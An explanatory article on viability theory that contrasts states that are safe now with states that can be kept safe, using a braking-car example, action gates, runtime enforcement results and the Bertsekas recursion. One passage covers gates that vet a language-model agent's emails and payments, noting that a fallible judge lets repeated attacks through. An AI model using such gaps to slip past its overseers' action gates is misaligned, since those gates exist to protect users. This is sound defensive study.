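# Viability kernels: the difference between states that are safe now and states that can be kept safe

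## What is the difference between a safe state and a recoverable state?

Viability theory is a branch of mathematics about systems that must stay within limits while they change. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed it from the 1970s onward, with economies and living things in mind more than machines, and engineers have since applied it to robots, aircraft and drug dosing. A system can be within its limits now but have no way of staying there, a distinction that everyday talk about safety tends to blur. For example, a car 25 metres from a wall has not hit it yet, but if the car is going fast enough, the driver can do nothing to prevent a crash.

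The distinction matters most when a person or device approves actions one at a time, because an action can lead to a state that breaks no rule but makes a later violation unavoidable.

### A car and a wall

A car is driving along a straight road towards a wall and cannot steer. Its *state* is everything about it at a given moment that affects what can happen next, which here is its distance to the wall and its speed. An *action* is a choice open to the driver at that moment, such as pressing the brake or the accelerator. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the present state and the action. For example, if the driver holds a speed of 20 metres per second (72 km/h) for one second, the car ends up 20 metres closer to the wall. The next state may also depend on a *disturbance*, an influence that the driver does not choose, such as a patch of ice or a gust of wind.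 There are no disturbances in this example.

The *safe set*, K, contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. The car must not run into the wall, so K contains every combination of speed and distance in which the car is still on the near side of the wall. A state in K is a *safe state*, and a state outside K is a *failure*. One measurement is enough to tell whether a state is safe. Most robots check safety this way, according to Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a dissertation from Technische Universität Berlin. They keep a map of occupied cells, or a function that stores the distance to the nearest obstacle, and check that the robot does not overlap with anything. This check is quick and accurate about the present, but it does not account for how fast the robot is moving or how hard it can brake.

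Suppose the car's brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second squared, which means that they take 5 metres per second off the speed in every second. From speed v the car then needs v/5 seconds to stop. Its average speed on the way is v/2, so the stopping distance in metres is

v/2 × v/5 = v²/10.

The stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2b), where b is the maximum deceleration of the brakes. Derajić also uses this formula. Doubling the speed makes the stopping distance four times as long, so the car needs 10 metres at 10 m/s and 40 metres at 20 m/s.

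When the car is 25 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, its state is safe because it hasn't hit anything yet. But it needs 40 metres to stop. With the brakes fully on, it reaches the wall after about a second and a half, still moving at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). If the driver never brakes, it hits the wall at 72 km/h. The driver can still affect how bad the crash will be but can't prevent it.

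A state like this is a *dead end*, a safe state from which the system eventually fails whatever anyone does. A *recoverable state* is a safe state from which some way of acting keeps the system safe forever. Every safe state is one or the other, and for the car, the stopping distance determines which.

| Speed towards the wall | Distance to the wall | Stopping distance | The state is |
|---|---|---|---|
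| 0 m/s | 1 m | 0 m | recoverable |
| 10 m/s | 25 m | 10 m | recoverable |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 40 m | recoverable |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 40 m | a dead end |
| 30 m/s | 80 m | 90 m | a dead end |

A car driving away from the wall is recoverable at any distance. A car heading toward the wall at 20 m/s with exactly 40 metres left stops with its bumper at the wall, and it is a matter of convention whether that counts as safe. Derajić counts it as safe and builds a margin into the measured distance, so that zero means no margin is left, not that the car has touched the wall.

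Whether a state is recoverable depends on the car's speed as well as its distance from the wall. The parked car one metre from the wall can stay safe indefinitely, while the one 80 metres away can no longer avoid hitting it. At 25 metres, the state is recoverable only if the car is travelling at about 15.8 m/s (57 km/h) or less.

A "recoverable" state is also only one that can be kept safe, not one that necessarily will be. The driver travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the wall, has 10 metres more than they need to stop, and covers them in half a second. If the driver takes any longer to start braking, the state becomes a dead end, although the wall is still almost 40 metres away.

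### Where dead ends come from

The size of the dead-end region depends on what the system can do. If the car's brakes were twice as strong, it would stop from 20 m/s in 20 metres, so the state at 25 metres would become recoverable. With half the braking force, as might happen on a wet road, it would need 80 metres. The safety rule, and therefore K, is the same in all three cases. Maidens, Kaynama and colleagues point out in *Lagrangian methods for approximating the viability kernel in high-dimensional systems* that dead ends arise because control is limited. One of their applications is a six-variable model of the anaesthetic propofol in children. A pump can add such a drug but cannot remove it, so the concentration in the body can be below its ceiling but already certain to exceed it.

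This is why failure is usually easier to define than recoverability. An engineer can specify the states that a robot must never enter without knowing much about how the robot moves. But the engineer needs to know the dynamics and the limits on every action to work out which states the robot can avoid failure from. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a walking robot that has stumbled beyond saving but has not yet hit the ground, and a car on a slope too steep for its engine. The car will roll down into the forbidden region whatever the driver does, but it counts as safe until it gets there. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that a controller instructed to avoid failure at every step may reach a step where it cannot obey.

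In more complex settings, the shape of the dead-end region can be hard to guess. LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of the textbook *Planning Algorithms*, begins with a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 metres from a large wall. This state is clearly unrecoverable, because the vehicle would need 77 metres to stop with the brakes assumed above. A robot that can steer can swerve around a small obstacle, so its direction of travel matters as well as its speed. LaValle's most instructive case is a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. Once inside, it may have no way to avoid a crash, however far it is from the nearest rock when it enters. If so, every state in the cave is a dead end. The states outside from which the plane can no longer avoid flying in are also dead ends, even though they may look like open sky.

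Moving obstacles enlarge the region further. Derajić points out that when another vehicle is about to cross a robot's path, the robot's state can be unrecoverable even at a considerable distance, because the vehicle closes part of the gap.

### Gates and fallbacks

An *action gate* is a component that approves, refuses or replaces each proposed action before it takes effect. Engineers mostly call it a safety filter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, contrasts it with an alarm, which cannot stop anything unless some component has the authority to intervene. The survey therefore divides a safety filter into a monitor that evaluates commands and a mechanism that replaces unsafe ones.

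When the gate refuses a proposed action, it uses a *fallback* instead, which is an action or plan known in advance. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, describe the usual arrangement for robots, in which a planner proposes an action and the filter either allows it or hands control to a "backup policy", a fixed rule that picks an action in every state.

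In the car, the gate would sit between the pedals and the wheels, and the natural fallback is full braking. Suppose the driver presses the accelerator at 20 m/s, 60 metres from the wall. If the gate blocks the command and brakes at once, the car stops with 20 metres to spare. If it doesn't brake until the wall is 25 metres away, the car hits the wall. The gate fully controls the brakes in both cases, but only in the first does it brake while the state is still recoverable.

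### Other things people mean by "recoverable"

In ordinary speech, a system recovers when it fails and then returns to a safe state. A fish stock recovers in this sense if it drops below its legal minimum and grows back once the boats stay in port. But if the rule was never to go below the minimum, the regrowth doesn't undo the violation. Massiani and colleagues exclude such recoveries by assumption, since in their model a system that enters failure never leaves it. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) defines a separate set alongside the viability kernel, the *capture basin*, which contains the states from which a system can reach a chosen target. A state below the minimum can be in the capture basin of the healthy stock levels, but it cannot be recoverable in the sense used here, because it is not safe to begin with.

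Software engineers are more likely to take "recoverable" to mean that an action can be undone, as when they restore a deleted file from a copy. Here, a state can be recoverable even if the action that led to it can't be undone. LaValle considers a car with no reverse gear that has driven into a blind alley. The car may be trapped because it can't undo the turn, but its state is recoverable because it can stop and stand still indefinitely without colliding.

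Some recent papers on safety filters use "recoverable" slightly more narrowly than defined above. Mootz and colleagues and *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such methods, define the "recoverable set" of one particular policy as the states from which that policy avoids failure for a fixed time and ends in a region where the system is known to be able to remain safely. Every state in this set is recoverable, but the set may omit states from which only a different policy would avoid failure. If the car's fallback were to brake at half force, it would need 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so a car at 60 metres would fall outside the set even though full braking would easily stop it in time.

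### One idea, several names

Researchers in different fields defined the set of recoverable states independently. In control theory, *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) examines when a controller can keep a system in a given region forever, whatever values the uncertain influences on it take. Bertsekas called a region "strongly reachable" if the controller can keep the system inside it from every starting state in it, and looked for the largest such region within the given one.

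Aubin came to the question from the social sciences. Aubin (1982), in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, argued that nobody can predict an economy the way a physicist predicts a pendulum, because its future surroundings are unknown and many paths are open to it at any moment. One can still ask which paths obey the constraints at every instant. The paper's example is a market in which consumers share scarce goods, and it asks whether prices can move so that total consumption never exceeds what is available. The set of all recoverable states is called the *viability kernel*. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which applies the idea to ecosystems, traces the term to Aubin's 1991 book on the theory.

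Roboticists drew the same boundary by defining the states from which a robot cannot recover. Fraichard and Asama, in *Inevitable collision states* (2004), defined a state as an inevitable collision state if a collision eventually occurs no matter what path the robot follows from it. Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari, in *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* (2015), stated that when the safety rule is to avoid collisions, the viability kernel consists of all states that are not inevitable collision states.

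Control engineers today usually call the viability kernel the *maximal controlled-invariant set* in K. A set is controlled-invariant if every state in it has at least one available action that keeps the next state in the set. The kernel is the largest such set that fits inside K, but smaller ones can exist. For example, the single state in which the car is parked 10 metres from the wall forms a controlled-invariant set, because the car can stay parked.

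Some of these terms vary in meaning between authors. In 1982 Aubin used "viability domain" for K, the region that the constraints allow, but *Ecosystem Viable Yields* uses it for a control-invariant set. Eisele and colleagues warn that some authors reserve "safe" for states that are recoverable. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) notes that definitions of a failure state often include every state from which catastrophe is inevitable, so a state can count as a failure before anything has gone wrong. LaValle includes collisions themselves among the inevitable collision states, but Derajić does not.

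| Name in the literature | What it corresponds to | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint set | safe set (K) | Derajić |
| Admissible space | safe set (K) | Bouguerra and colleagues |
| Viable state | recoverable state | Eisele and colleagues |
| Maximal safe set | viability kernel | Derajić |
| Controlled invariant set, in the sense of the largest one | viability kernel | Maidens and colleagues |
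| Largest strongly reachable set | viability kernel | Bertsekas |
| Complement of the inevitable collision states | viability kernel, if the rule is to avoid collisions | Bouguerra and colleagues |
| Region of inevitable collision | dead ends and collisions together | LaValle |
| Unviability kernel | dead ends and failures together | Massiani and colleagues |
| Safety filter | action gate | Mootz and colleagues |
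| Backup policy | fallback | Mootz and colleagues |

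## When does checking only the next state fail, and when is it enough?

The simplest rule for an action gate is the *next-state check*, in which the gate predicts the state that a proposed action leads to and approves the action if that state is safe. This requires only the one-step dynamics and a test for whether a state is in K. The check keeps the system safe as long as some available action leads to another safe state, but it can allow the system to enter a safe state from which no action does.

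### A car that passes every check

Suppose a gate applies the next-state check to the car once a second. The car starts 105 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. Each second, the driver can coast at constant speed or brake at up to 5 m/s². The driver can also accelerate, but that only gets the car to the wall sooner. The driver coasts for four seconds and then brakes as hard as the car can.

| Time | Distance to the wall | Speed | Stopping distance | Proposed action | State one second later | Gate's decision |
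|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 105 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | coast | 85 m, 20 m/s | approve |
| 1 s | 85 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | coast | 65 m, 20 m/s | approve |
| 2 s | 65 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | coast | 45 m, 20 m/s | approve |
| 3 s | 45 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | coast | 25 m, 20 m/s | approve |
| 4 s | 25 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | brake | 7.5 m, 15 m/s | approve |
| 5 s | 7.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | anything | in the wall | refuse |

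In the second after the driver starts to brake, the speed falls from 20 to 15 m/s. The average is 17.5 m/s, so the car covers 17.5 of its 25 metres and has 7.5 left. In another second of full braking it would travel 12.5 metres, so no available action leads to a safe state. The gate rejects them all, but the car keeps moving. Even under full braking, it hits the wall about half a second later at about 12 m/s.

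The gate made the crash unavoidable two seconds before that refusal, when it approved coasting from 45 metres to 25. At 45 metres, the car had 5 metres more than it needed to stop. Full braking from there would have taken it to 27.5, 15 and 7.5 metres and brought it to rest 5 metres from the wall.

The gate applied its rule correctly every time, but the rule is faulty because it tests whether the next state is safe and not whether that state has a safe successor. Adding a test for one safe successor would not have saved the car either. The state at 25 metres has a safe successor, 7.5 metres at 15 m/s, but that successor has no safe successor itself. More frequent checks would have made the gate step in even later. With ten checks a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the gate would approve coasting until the wall was about 2 metres away.

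*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters, avoids the trap by reserving the word "safe" for recoverable states.

### The exact condition

A guarantee has to hold whatever the driver proposes, so it must cover every state that *can arise*, meaning the starting state, which must be safe, and every state that some sequence of approved actions leads to. The next-state check guarantees permanent safety exactly when each of these states has at least one available action that leads to a safe state.

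The condition is sufficient. From any state that can arise, the gate approves the proposed action if it leads to a safe state and otherwise replaces it with one that does. The condition ensures that such an action exists, so the next state is safe either way. That next state can also arise, because an action that passes the check led to it, so the same argument applies to every later step.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose a state that can arise has no action leading to a safe state. The driver can reach that state through a sequence of actions that the gate approves, and the system then fails at the next step.

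A dead end does no harm if no sequence of approved actions can reach it. But if the gate has to work from every safe starting state, checking only the next state is enough only when the safe set K is control-invariant. K then contains no dead ends and equals the viability kernel. The car's safe set is not control-invariant because it includes states such as 7.5 metres at 15 m/s. It would be control-invariant if the brakes could stop the car instantly.

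Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, proved the same condition for programs that must respond at every tick of a clock, such as the software in a pacemaker. Their gate can change the program's inputs and outputs, but it cannot halt or delay anything. They represent a rule as a diagram of states connected by arrows, with one state for the violation, and discard any state that the system cannot reach. A gate can enforce the rule if and only if every remaining non-violating state has an arrow to a non-violating state.

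In one of their examples, the first event breaks no rule but leads to a state from which every further event is a violation. They also require the gate to leave permitted events alone, so it has to let the first event through and cannot prevent a violation at the next tick. They fix this by rewriting the rule so that the first event already counts as a violation. The gate then refuses an event that the original rule allowed. In another example, every possible first event leads to such a state, so rewriting the rule doesn't help.

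For many rules as written, checking only the next state is enough. When Pinisetty and colleagues tried their method on a simulated pacemaker, one rule was that signals for the upper and lower chambers of the heart must never coincide. A gate can always satisfy this rule by dropping one of the two signals, so it never reaches a state where every option breaks the rule. Enforcement added about 12% to the average running time of the pacemaker and a faulty simulated heart.

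Checking only the next state can therefore be enough, if it is checked against the right set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, describes one-step-ahead filters that guarantee safety because the system, under the filter, never leaves the set they test against. The car's gate used the wrong set. If it had approved only states with enough room to stop, it would have prevented the car from coasting from 45 metres to 25, and braking would still have worked.

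### When refusing is enough

The proof relies on a gate that can replace a bad proposal with a good one. Many gates can only reject proposals, and whether that is enough depends on what happens after a rejection.

Checking only the next state is enough if doing nothing, which programmers call a *no-op*, always leaves a safe state safe. Every safe state then has at least one action that leads to a safe state, so the safe set is control-invariant and contains no dead ends. The gate needs no fallback except refusal.

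Suppose a spending limit lets a payment agent send any one recipient at most £100 a day, and the agent has already sent £80. If it proposes to send another £30, the gate refuses and the total stays at £80. If it proposes £20, the gate approves and the total reaches the limit. The gate must then refuse every further transfer to that recipient until midnight, which it can do because keeping money in the account breaks no rule. The agent has fewer options, but unlike the car at 7.5 metres, it still has a safe one.

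Computer security has long relied on gates of this sort. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied *execution monitors*, which watch a running program and terminate it when its next step would violate a policy. Firewalls and most operating system protection mechanisms are execution monitors. One of Schneider's examples is a policy that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. If it has and then tries to send a message, the monitor terminates it, so it can't send that message or any later one.

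Schneider showed that execution monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which are policies whose violations each occur at a definite point and cannot be remedied afterward. The ban on messages is a safety property, but a requirement that every customer who pays eventually receives the service is not, because the service may still come no matter how long the customer has waited.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extended this line of work to agents that use a language model to send emails, move money and edit files. These actions often can't be undone, so the gate has to decide on each one beforehand. Ray's running example is an assistant with access to email and payments. Its policies include a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything once the user has revoked access.

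Ray requires two things of a gate. No sequence of proposals may lead to a violation, and the gate must never alter a sequence that complies with the policy. The theorem is that a deterministic gate can meet both requirements, for a policy that permits at least one course of action, exactly when

- the policy is a safety property, and
- the gate's memory, which consists of a finite set of internal states plus registers and counters, is sufficient to recognise every *good* history, meaning a sequence of past actions that can still continue without a violation.

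The gate may also use the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a message contains personal information. The theorem assumes these answers are correct, but in practice they often come from a judge that can make mistakes.

One half of the proof constructs the gate, which tracks the history and refuses exactly those actions that would turn a good history into a bad one. This is a next-state check in which the state is the history so far. An approved action leads to a good history by construction. A refusal replaces the action with a no-op. Since Ray judges policies only by their external effects, the history after a refusal is unchanged and still good.

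For the other half, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then some endless sequence of actions violates it, even though every finite opening part could still be continued into a compliant sequence. The gate may not alter compliant sequences, so it has to allow every action and so allows the violation. Ray's example is the policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate has to decide on the payment before anyone knows whether the confirmation will come.

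*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a similar theorem. The proof also takes the proposals one at a time, and a refusal again leaves the record of actions unchanged. This is often a fair description of software agents whose rules concern only what they do.

### When refusing is not enough

A simple way to test the assumption that the no-op is harmless is to suppose that the gate rejects every proposal from now on. If the system can still break a rule, the assumption is false and the gate needs another fallback.

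Moving vehicles fail this test. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier condition to systems that keep moving between ticks. Its example is a car with cruise control that must stay more than 10 metres behind another car driving at 50 km/h. The controller can issue a command every second, and if the gate suppresses one, the previous command stays in force until another replaces it. Nine seconds into the example, the gate suppressed a command to accelerate. The car kept cruising, and the gap kept shrinking by more than 5 metres a second. At about 10.7 seconds, the gate had to insert its own command to slow the car down.

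The cars were still about 70 metres apart at that point because the gate's thresholds took braking into account. Sarwar and colleagues had worked backwards from the 10-metre rule and the car's maximum braking to find the highest allowable speed at each distance, and they based the thresholds on those speeds.

Deadlines cause the same problem even when nothing is moving. Schneider considered a policy that no user may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, since the violation occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor can't enforce it by terminating the program, because time keeps passing. If the policy sets the limit in program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, because a terminated program takes no more steps.

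Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built this distinction into the theory by separating the events that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation results from an event that it can prevent. They compare two policies:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for 3 time units. The monitor can enforce this by refusing logins until enough time has passed.
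- A delivery must follow each request within 3 time units. If three ticks have passed without a delivery, nothing has gone wrong yet. The fourth tick is the violation, and the monitor cannot refuse it.

Whether the system is recoverable after the request depends on what the gate can do. A gate that can make the delivery itself could still meet the deadline, but one that can only refuse actions or terminate the program cannot guarantee that the delivery happens on time.

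A debt that accrues interest, like a deadline, can lead to a violation even when the gate blocks every action. Suppose an account's debt must never exceed £1,000, the current debt is £970, and interest is 2% a month. If the gate refuses every purchase, the debt still grows to £989.40 after one month and about £1,009 after two. A repayment would keep the debt within the limit, but a gate that only blocks spending can't make one.

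When a process has already started, the gate may detect a violation too late to prevent it. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, describe a service that lends a resource to untrusted programs and is meant to prevent two of them from using it at once. Once a program has the resource, the service can neither take it back nor halt the program. A program can declare that it has finished, and the service may then lend the resource to another.

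If a monitor only detects programs that use the resource after declaring that they have finished, it may act too late, because a second program may already have the resource and the service cannot take it away from either. As with the car at 45 metres, the decision that mattered came earlier, when the monitor allowed the declaration. To judge the declaration then, the monitor would have to determine whether the program will ever use the resource again, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

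Refusing an action can have consequences even when that action was the only way to break a rule. Ray notes that the theorem does not account for how long a refusal takes, whether the agent notices and remembers it, or whether the agent tries again. Modeling such effects requires dynamics, as in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), where each action a language-model agent takes changes the state of the world.

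Ray gives an example of two systems that behave identically until a gate intervenes. After a refusal, one stops safely and the other may propose a new violation. A gate that always judges correctly refuses again, so the guarantee still holds, although the gate has to intervene more often. If the gate sometimes misjudges, each new attempt is another chance for a violation to get through. In Ray's experiments with a language-model agent, a few attacks succeeded only when the gate was on.

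## What is the viability kernel, and how is it found?

The stopping distance gives the car's viability kernel in one formula, but few systems are so simple. Finding the kernel for other systems takes a general definition and a procedure that uses only the safe set, the available actions and the dynamics.

### The definition in continuous and discrete time

Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, a textbook chapter, defines the viability kernel of K as the set of starting states in K from which at least one path stays in K at all later times. When time runs continuously, the dynamics give the rate at which the state changes,

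x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t)),

where x(t) is the state at time t, u(t) is the action at that time and x′(t) is the rate of change. For such a system, Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016), in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel*, write the definition in symbols:

Viab(K) = { x ∈ K | there is a u ∈ 𝒰 such that φ(t, x, u) ∈ K for all t ≥ 0 }.

- x is the starting state, and x ∈ K means that it belongs to the safe set.
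- u is a complete plan, which assigns an available action to every moment from now on, and 𝒰 is the set of all such plans.
- φ(t, x, u) is the state at time t if the system starts at x and follows the plan u.

For the car, x consists of the distance d to the wall and the speed v towards it, and a plan is a braking schedule. If the car is moving towards the wall, its state is in the kernel when d is at least v²/10. (From here on, a car that comes to rest with its bumper against the wall counts as safe.)

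The definition requires a single plan that keeps the system safe forever. A weaker condition would require only that, for every time t, some plan keeps the system safe until t. A state can meet this weaker condition even if every plan from it eventually fails.

When the system moves in steps, f gives the next state itself instead of a rate:

xₙ₊₁ = f(xₙ, uₙ), with uₙ ∈ U(xₙ).

Here xₙ is the state after n steps, and U(xₙ) is the set of actions available in that state. The kernel consists of every x₀ in K for which some endless sequence of actions u₀, u₁, u₂, … keeps xₙ in K for every n.

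The two versions can have very different kernels even when they use the same expression for f. Aubin shows this with logistic growth, a standard population model, under the requirement that the population x stay between 0 and 1. If rx(1 − x) is the rate of change, a population that starts between 0 and 1 stays there, whatever the growth rate r. If the same expression gives the next state and r is 5, a population of 0.5 jumps to 1.25. For every r above 4, the kernel of the stepwise system is a scattered set of points that contains no interval. A stepwise approximation of the continuous model would instead add the rate, multiplied by a short time step, to the current population.

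### Which actions keep a state recoverable

To stay in the kernel, one also needs to know which actions are acceptable in each state. The *regulation map* lists them. In discrete time, Aubin defines it for every state x in the kernel as

R(x) = { u ∈ U(x) | f(x, u) ∈ Viab(K) }.

Suppose the car is 45 metres from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and the driver makes one decision a second. If the driver brakes at 4 m/s², the car is 27 metres from the wall a second later, moving at 16 m/s, and needs 25.6 metres to stop. If the driver brakes at 3 m/s², it has 26.5 metres left at 17 m/s and needs 28.9 metres. For this state, the regulation map therefore contains braking at 4 or 5 m/s², but not braking at 3 m/s² or coasting.

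If x is recoverable, R(x) contains at least one action. A recoverable state has a plan that keeps the system safe forever, and the rest of that plan still keeps it safe after the first step, so the next state is recoverable too. A driver who starts in the kernel and picks any action from R(x) at every step therefore never leaves it. The driver needs no memory or clock, because R(x) depends only on the present state. Adding any other action to R(x) would break this guarantee, because every action outside R(x) leads to a dead end or straight to failure.

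A system that leaves the kernel cannot get back in without failing first. If a safe path led from a state outside the kernel to one inside it, the system could follow that path and then stay safe forever, so the starting state would have been in the kernel too.

### Nagumo's condition at the boundary

In continuous time there is no next state to test, so the test must use the direction in which the state is moving. From the interior of a set, a short enough movement in any direction stays inside, so the test is needed only at the boundary, where the state must move inward or along the boundary. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo turned this idea into a theorem in 1942.

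Aubin (2018), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, a set of lecture notes, states Nagumo's condition for a system in which nobody chooses anything, so that the velocity f(x) depends only on the state:

f(x) ∈ T_K(x) for every x in K.

T_K(x) is the *contingent cone*, the set of directions in which the state can move from x without heading out of K. More precisely, a direction v belongs to the cone if, for some sequence of step sizes h shrinking to zero, the distance from x + hv to K becomes negligible compared with h. This definition also works at corners, where the boundary has no single tangent. If K includes its boundary, f is continuous, and the velocity grows at most linearly with the size of the state, the condition holds exactly when every starting point in K has at least one path that stays in K forever.

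The condition is necessary because if a path from x stays in K, its position after a short time h is in K and differs from x + hf(x) by an amount that is tiny compared with h. To prove the converse, Aubin builds a path out of short straight steps, moving to the nearest point of K after each one. The condition makes these corrections negligible compared with the steps. As the steps get shorter, some sequence of the resulting zigzag paths converges to a true path that never leaves K.

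When someone does choose the actions, at least one action in each state has to satisfy the condition. Under mild assumptions about the dynamics, the viability kernel is the largest closed subset of K in which every state has such an action.

In the car example, the boundary of the safe set K is the wall, where d = 0. If the car is there and still moving forward, d is falling at the rate v. Braking reduces v only gradually, so every available action takes the state out of K.

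The boundary of the kernel is the curve d = v²/10. If the driver brakes at b metres per second squared, the spare distance d − v²/10 changes at the rate

−v + vb/5.

With full braking, b = 5 and the rate is zero, so the state moves along the curve until the car stops. With weaker braking, the rate is negative and the state leaves the kernel. Full braking is therefore the only acceptable action for a driver on the curve, though a driver with distance to spare can briefly take any action.

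The same test can prove that a region belongs to the kernel before the whole kernel is known. Monnet and colleagues applied it to a car on a hilly road with a cliff at each end. The car has a speed limit in both directions and an engine that is weak compared with gravity. They took states where the car stands still on a hilltop or in a valley and drew an ellipse around each in the plane of position and speed. At every point on each ellipse, some action moved the state strictly inward, so the car could stay inside forever. They then added any small box of states from which they could prove that the car can reach this region without leaving K.

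### Working backwards from the safe set

In discrete time, one can also start with the whole safe set and remove what doesn't belong. Bertsekas set out the procedure in 1972:

K₀ = K

Kₙ₊₁ = { x ∈ Kₙ | f(x, u) ∈ Kₙ for some u ∈ U(x) }.

The first round keeps every safe state that has at least one action leading to a safe state and discards the rest. For some of the remaining states, every such action may lead to a state that was just discarded, so the next round applies the same test to the smaller set. After n rounds, the set Kₙ contains the states from which the system can stay safe for at least n more steps. Bertsekas also allowed for disturbances, and kept a state only if a single action worked for every value the disturbance could take.

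Consider a system with six safe states, A to F, and one failure state, X.

| State | Possible next states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | B or C | stays, because B stays |
| B | A | stays, because A stays |
| C | D | round 3 discards it, because D has gone |
| D | E or X | round 2 discards it, because E has gone |
| E | X | round 1 discards it |
| F | F | stays |

The fourth round discards nothing, so the kernel consists of A, B and F. If a state is discarded in round n, a system starting there will fail by step n. For example, C is discarded in the third round, so a system starting there will fail by the third step.

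A next-state check would allow the moves from A to C, C to D and D to E, but the only move from E leads to an unsafe state. The regulation map for A contains only the move to B. The system can then stay safe forever by moving back and forth between A and B, without coming to rest.

When a round discards no states, the set is a *fixed point* of the recursion, and further rounds leave it unchanged. Every state in the set has an action that leads to a state in the set, so the set is control-invariant.

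The viability kernel is also the largest control-invariant set within K. To see why, let D be any control-invariant subset of K. The recursion starts from all of K, which includes D. As long as all of D remains, each state in D has an action that leads to a state in D, so it passes the test and is kept for the next round. The recursion therefore never removes a state of D, and the kernel contains D. In the example, {F} and {A, B} are both control-invariant, and the kernel is their union.

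This fixed point is the viability kernel as Aubin defines it. Every state in it is recoverable, because the system can keep taking actions that hold it in the set. The fixed point also contains every recoverable state. Each recoverable state has an action that leads to a recoverable state, so together they form a control-invariant set, and the recursion never removes a member of such a set.

If the number of safe states is finite, the recursion always ends, because every round either discards at least one state or reaches the fixed point. With six safe states, at most six rounds can discard any.

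The finite computation then determines which states can be kept safe forever. Aubin points out that simulation can't do this in general, because a computer produces only finitely many steps of any path, and a path that has been safe so far may fail later. But the recursion needs a table of all the states, which becomes very large when the state has more than four or five variables.

### When the recursion never ends

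If K contains infinitely many states, every round may discard something. The states left after all the rounds include the whole kernel, because no round discards a recoverable state, but they can also include dead ends.

Suppose that in a starting state S we can choose any whole number n, after which the system passes through n safe states and then fails. S survives every round, because we can always choose an n large enough to keep the system safe for the required number of steps. But every n is finite, so S is a dead end: the system eventually fails whatever we choose.

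In round k, the recursion removes the states on the chains that are k steps from failure. After infinitely many rounds, only S is left. No action from S leads to a surviving state, so the kernel is empty, even though the system can survive any chosen finite number of steps starting from S.

Bertsekas constructed a case in which the state is a single number. The safe set consists of the interval from −2 to 2 and four separate points, −6, −5, 5 and 6. The control is a number between −2 and 2. After n rounds, the recursion leaves

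- the four separate points,
- all numbers strictly between −1 and 1, and
- two slivers, one running from just above 1 up to 1 + 2⁻ⁿ and the other its mirror image below −1.

From a state between −1 and 1, the system can keep going only by landing in one of the slivers. The closer it lands to 1, the longer it lasts. It has nine more safe steps if it lands a thousandth above 1, and 19 if it lands a millionth above. But if it lands exactly on 1, it fails at the next step.

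The slivers shrink to nothing, but the interval between −1 and 1 remains after every round, even though none of its states is recoverable. The points −5 and 5 also remain, but from them the system can at best enter that interval. The kernel contains only −6 and 6. If the safe set did not include the four separate points, the kernel would be empty, but the recursion would still leave the whole interval.

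Bertsekas also proved that this cannot happen if, from some round on, the combinations of state and action that pass the test form a *compact* set. A set of numbers or vectors is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. This condition holds when K and the set of actions are both compact and the dynamics are continuous, meaning that a slight change in the state or the action changes the next state only slightly. In the counterexample, both sets are compact but the dynamics have jumps.

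Compactness helps because it provides one action that works for every round. A state x that survives all the rounds has, for each n, an action uₙ that leads into Kₙ. If the actions come from a compact set, some subsequence of u₁, u₂, u₃, … converges to an available action u. The sets Kₙ include their boundaries and each contains the next, so when the dynamics are continuous, u leads into all of them. Every surviving state therefore has an action that leads to another surviving state, so the surviving states form a control-invariant set, which must be the kernel. In the example with the chains, the choices 1, 2, 3, … grow without limit, so no subsequence converges.

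Even with compactness, the recursion may go on forever, but finitely many rounds can bring it as close to the kernel as one likes. Aubin gives an example in which the state x must stay between 0 and 1, and each step replaces it with either 3x or 3(1 − x). If x is in the middle third of the interval, both options give a number above 1, so the first round removes the middle third. Each later round removes the middle third of every remaining piece. After ten rounds, less than 2% of the original length remains.

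The kernel here is the Cantor set, which has infinitely many points but zero total length. It contains the point 3/4, which the second option leaves unchanged. Stopping the recursion early gives a set that still includes some states that cannot be kept safe.

### What an empty kernel means

Sometimes the recursion discards every state. Suppose F did not exist in the six-state example and A could go only to C. The fourth round would then discard A and the fifth would discard B, leaving the kernel empty. Aubin calls a safe set with an empty kernel a *repeller*.

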